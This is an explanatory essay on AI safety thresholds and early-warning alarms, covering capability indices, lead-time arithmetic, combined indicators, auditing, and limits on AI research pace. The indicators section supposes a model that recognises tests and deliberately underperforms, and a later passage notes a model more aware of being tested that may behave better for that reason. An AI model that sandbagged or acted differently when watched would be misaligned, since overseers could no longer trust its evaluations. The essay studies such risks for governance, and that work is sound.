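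The last step is to write down the response before anyone knows which model will trigger the warning. Karnofsky's commitments take the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with release or development delayed if the safeguards aren't ready. These may include making the model reliably refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from theft by a state, both of which are hard to do at short notice. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count of 12 company policies, of which nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting development.

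### What experts agreed on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how governments and companies should use thresholds. The team included researchers from Oxford and the OECD. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 responded to at least some of the 98 statements.

The survey asked about several kinds of threshold, including these three:

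| Type | What defines it | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computing used to train the model | Experts disagreed about its role, but widely agreed that it should not decide alone whether a risk is unacceptable |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, together with adequate safeguards | Limits of current tests make it hard to set and to check |
| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Experts did not agree on what a company should do after crossing a threshold, beyond disclosing it |

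An alarm should trigger a different response for each of the last two types. A company approaching a capability threshold needs time to finish its safeguards, while one approaching a red line needs time to stop, because no safeguard would be enough there.

Survey participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. They wanted several groups to set the thresholds, not companies or governments alone, and worried that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but this was not among the main points of agreement. Without a number, nobody can estimate how much time is left before a threshold is reached.

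Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never directly asked whether thresholds were suitable for AI, and may have implied that they were. Some participants questioned their suitability anyway. The results are better evidence of how experts would design thresholds than of how many experts want them.

### How much time an alarm gives

Suppose a developer believes that a model with an ECI of 190 could be dangerous, sets an alarm at 180, and has a model at 170. If scores rise by 14 points a year, the developer would expect the alarm in about 8.6 months and a potentially dangerous model about 8.6 months after that. If scores rose twice as fast, each interval would be about 4.3 months.

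Measurement error makes both dates uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, or about 3.4 points either way. An error of that size moves the date by about three months at 14 points a year and by about six weeks at 28 points a year. The wait is also half as long at the faster rate, so the error is the same share of the wait in both cases.

People who rely on public scores also lose the time between a model's first use inside a company and its release. 机器之心 lists AECI scores that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, including those of three unreleased models:

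| Month in 2026 | Released model | AECI | Unreleased model's AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 |

An alarm set at 180 on this index would have been triggered by the September internal model. No released Claude model had reached that score by early December, so someone watching only public models would have been at least two months behind. The gap was also growing. In November the best internal model led the best released one by 6.9 points, or about six months of progress at 13.6 points a year, the trend for Anthropic's leading models before Mythos Preview.

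Official reports can lag behind events too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that the report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Subtracting the error and the delay from the time between alarm and threshold shows how little may remain. This example assumes a delay of three months and an error in the unfavourable direction:

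| | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to rise 10 points | 8.6 months | 4.3 months |
| Lost if the true score is 3.4 points higher | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |
| Lost to the delay | 3 months | 3 months |
| **Time left to act** | **2.7 months** | **None** |

At the faster rate, outsiders would learn of the alarm at about the time a model crossed the threshold. A developer can work backwards from the time it needs to choose a safer alarm level:

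$$\text{margin} = \text{points a year} \times (\text{delay} + \text{preparation time}) + \text{error}$$

Here the delay and preparation time are in years. If each lasts three months, the alarm should be about 10.4 points below the threshold if the measure rises 14 points a year, and 17.4 points below if it rises 28. The developer should use the fastest rate it considers plausible, because AI that speeds up research could raise the rate after the developer has set the alarm.

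More frequent testing also helps. Testing every three months can add up to three months to the delay, and a model improving by 28 points a year could gain 7 points in that time. Testing internal models as soon as they are usable would remove much of the delay for the company, but outsiders would benefit only if somebody told them the results.

This assumes that the developer knows which index score corresponds to the dangerous ability. A general index is only loosely tied to any one danger, so estimating that score is a much larger source of error than the 3.4 points. The developer would need to check the estimate with direct tests of biology or hacking, and lower the alarm threshold if a model passed them at a lower index score than expected.

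### Combining several indicators

A developer could follow several indicators and act when any one of them reaches its alarm level. It would then miss fewer real dangers but respond to more false alarms. Waiting until all of them reach their alarm levels would have the opposite effect.

Suppose a developer has three indicators, each of which gives an alarm 80% of the time when a threshold is near and 10% of the time when none is. Their errors are independent, and a threshold is near in one of every ten periods checked.

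| Rule | Real dangers caught | False alarms in safe periods | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator | 99% | 27% | 29% |
| At least two | 90% | 3% | 78% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 98% |

Few companies would accept a rule that paused development if its alarms were usually false, but false alarms would matter much less if each one led only to a week of extra testing. The developer could therefore start the tests after one alarm and delay the model after two. Waiting for all three alarms would miss about half of the real dangers, which is hard to defend when a miss could be catastrophic.

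Indicators have already disagreed. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but that METR found the ECI did not speed up nearly as much. The change in loss might have triggered a warning under a rule that needed only one alarm, but would not have under a rule that required the indicators to agree. Nobody yet knows which response would have been better.

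The percentages in the table depend heavily on the assumption that the indicators fail independently. If all three missed exactly the same dangers, using them together would catch 80%, no more than using one. Partial overlap also matters. If a shared flaw prevented all three from raising an alarm for 15% of dangers, and each still caught 80% overall, the rule that needs only one alarm would catch 85% instead of 99%.

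AI measures share several flaws. The ECI and METR's time horizons both rely mostly on tasks that software can mark, so they can miss the same progress in work that needs judgement. A model that recognised tests and deliberately underperformed would also score lower on both. Agreement between two such indexes is therefore only weak evidence that either is right. A record of how a company uses its computing power can have other flaws, such as misleading labels, but a model's behaviour in a test doesn't affect it, so adding one would improve the warning more than adding another benchmark.

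### Kaplan's proposal

Pachocki proposes common limits that would rely largely on pretraining loss. In reply, Kaplan argues for using several measures. Both want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, how well monitoring holds up, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to 机器之心, Kaplan would also keep pretraining loss as an early warning and track how involved people remain in the research.

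These measures track different things. Loss can be measured before RL begins, but Kaplan treats it as a guide to the least a model can do. An index such as the ECI also reflects the effects of RL. The monitoring measure tracks how well the developer is protected, since a strong model is less dangerous if people would notice it misbehaving. The speed of research affects how much lead time an alarm gives.

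Anthropic has some evidence for Kaplan's worry that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards riskier, heavier RL. It compared four models that had gone through the same kind of training after pretraining. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. This fits the idea that stronger pretraining makes models easier to align, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

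The proposal depends on outside auditors because the public can't use the most important models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host evaluators inside their companies. 机器之心 describes evaluators with access like an employee's, who could test internal models directly. These evaluators could shorten the delay between a model's first use and the first outside measurement, if they are allowed to publish what they find.

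*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published in January before these arrangements, found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checking designed to work even if somebody is trying to deceive the auditors. A warning with only a few months of lead time needs something closer to the highest level, since a yearly audit could miss the whole approach to a threshold.

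### Two objections

Many critics expect developers to game any measure that becomes a limit. Their objection is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Kaplan replies, according to 机器之心, that some measures cost more to manipulate than others. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company can make its loss look worse at almost no cost. To lower its score on an index of practical ability, it has to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

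This answer is weaker for a model that the company never sells. A developer could build an internal model that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything the index tests. The measure of research speed might still reveal it, so to hide the model completely, the developer would have to manipulate both kinds of evidence while evaluators were on site. A company also has much less to gain from avoiding an alarm that starts extra tests than from avoiding one that stops development. Using several measures and a gradual response therefore makes gaming harder and less rewarding, but doesn't prevent it.

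The other objection is that limits on finished models let research continue to advance. In his reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman warns that a pause would probably end suddenly if China stole the better algorithms developed during it. A warning system can partly address this by triggering limits on research as well as on models.

One such limit is a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research. Faisal links Kaplan's measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait a set number of days after training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. At 14 points a year, a nine-month wait would keep the models doing research about 10.5 points behind the newest ones. For comparison, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks in late November. At the same rate,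 six weeks is equivalent to about 1.6 points, less than half of the measurement error in the earlier example.

Another option is to limit the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough on its own and would use it to prepare stronger rules. IFP, a think tank, would make such a shift conditional on automated research crossing a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move people and computing power to other work, such as new applications of existing AI.

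Limits on research are harder to check than limits on finished models, because research leaves no single product to test. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on research, including waiting periods, require verified reports of how companies use their computing power. Otherwise, a company could keep a new model away from its official research projects and run it on unmonitored chips. Auditors would therefore have to account for all of the company's chips, including those not assigned to its newest model.
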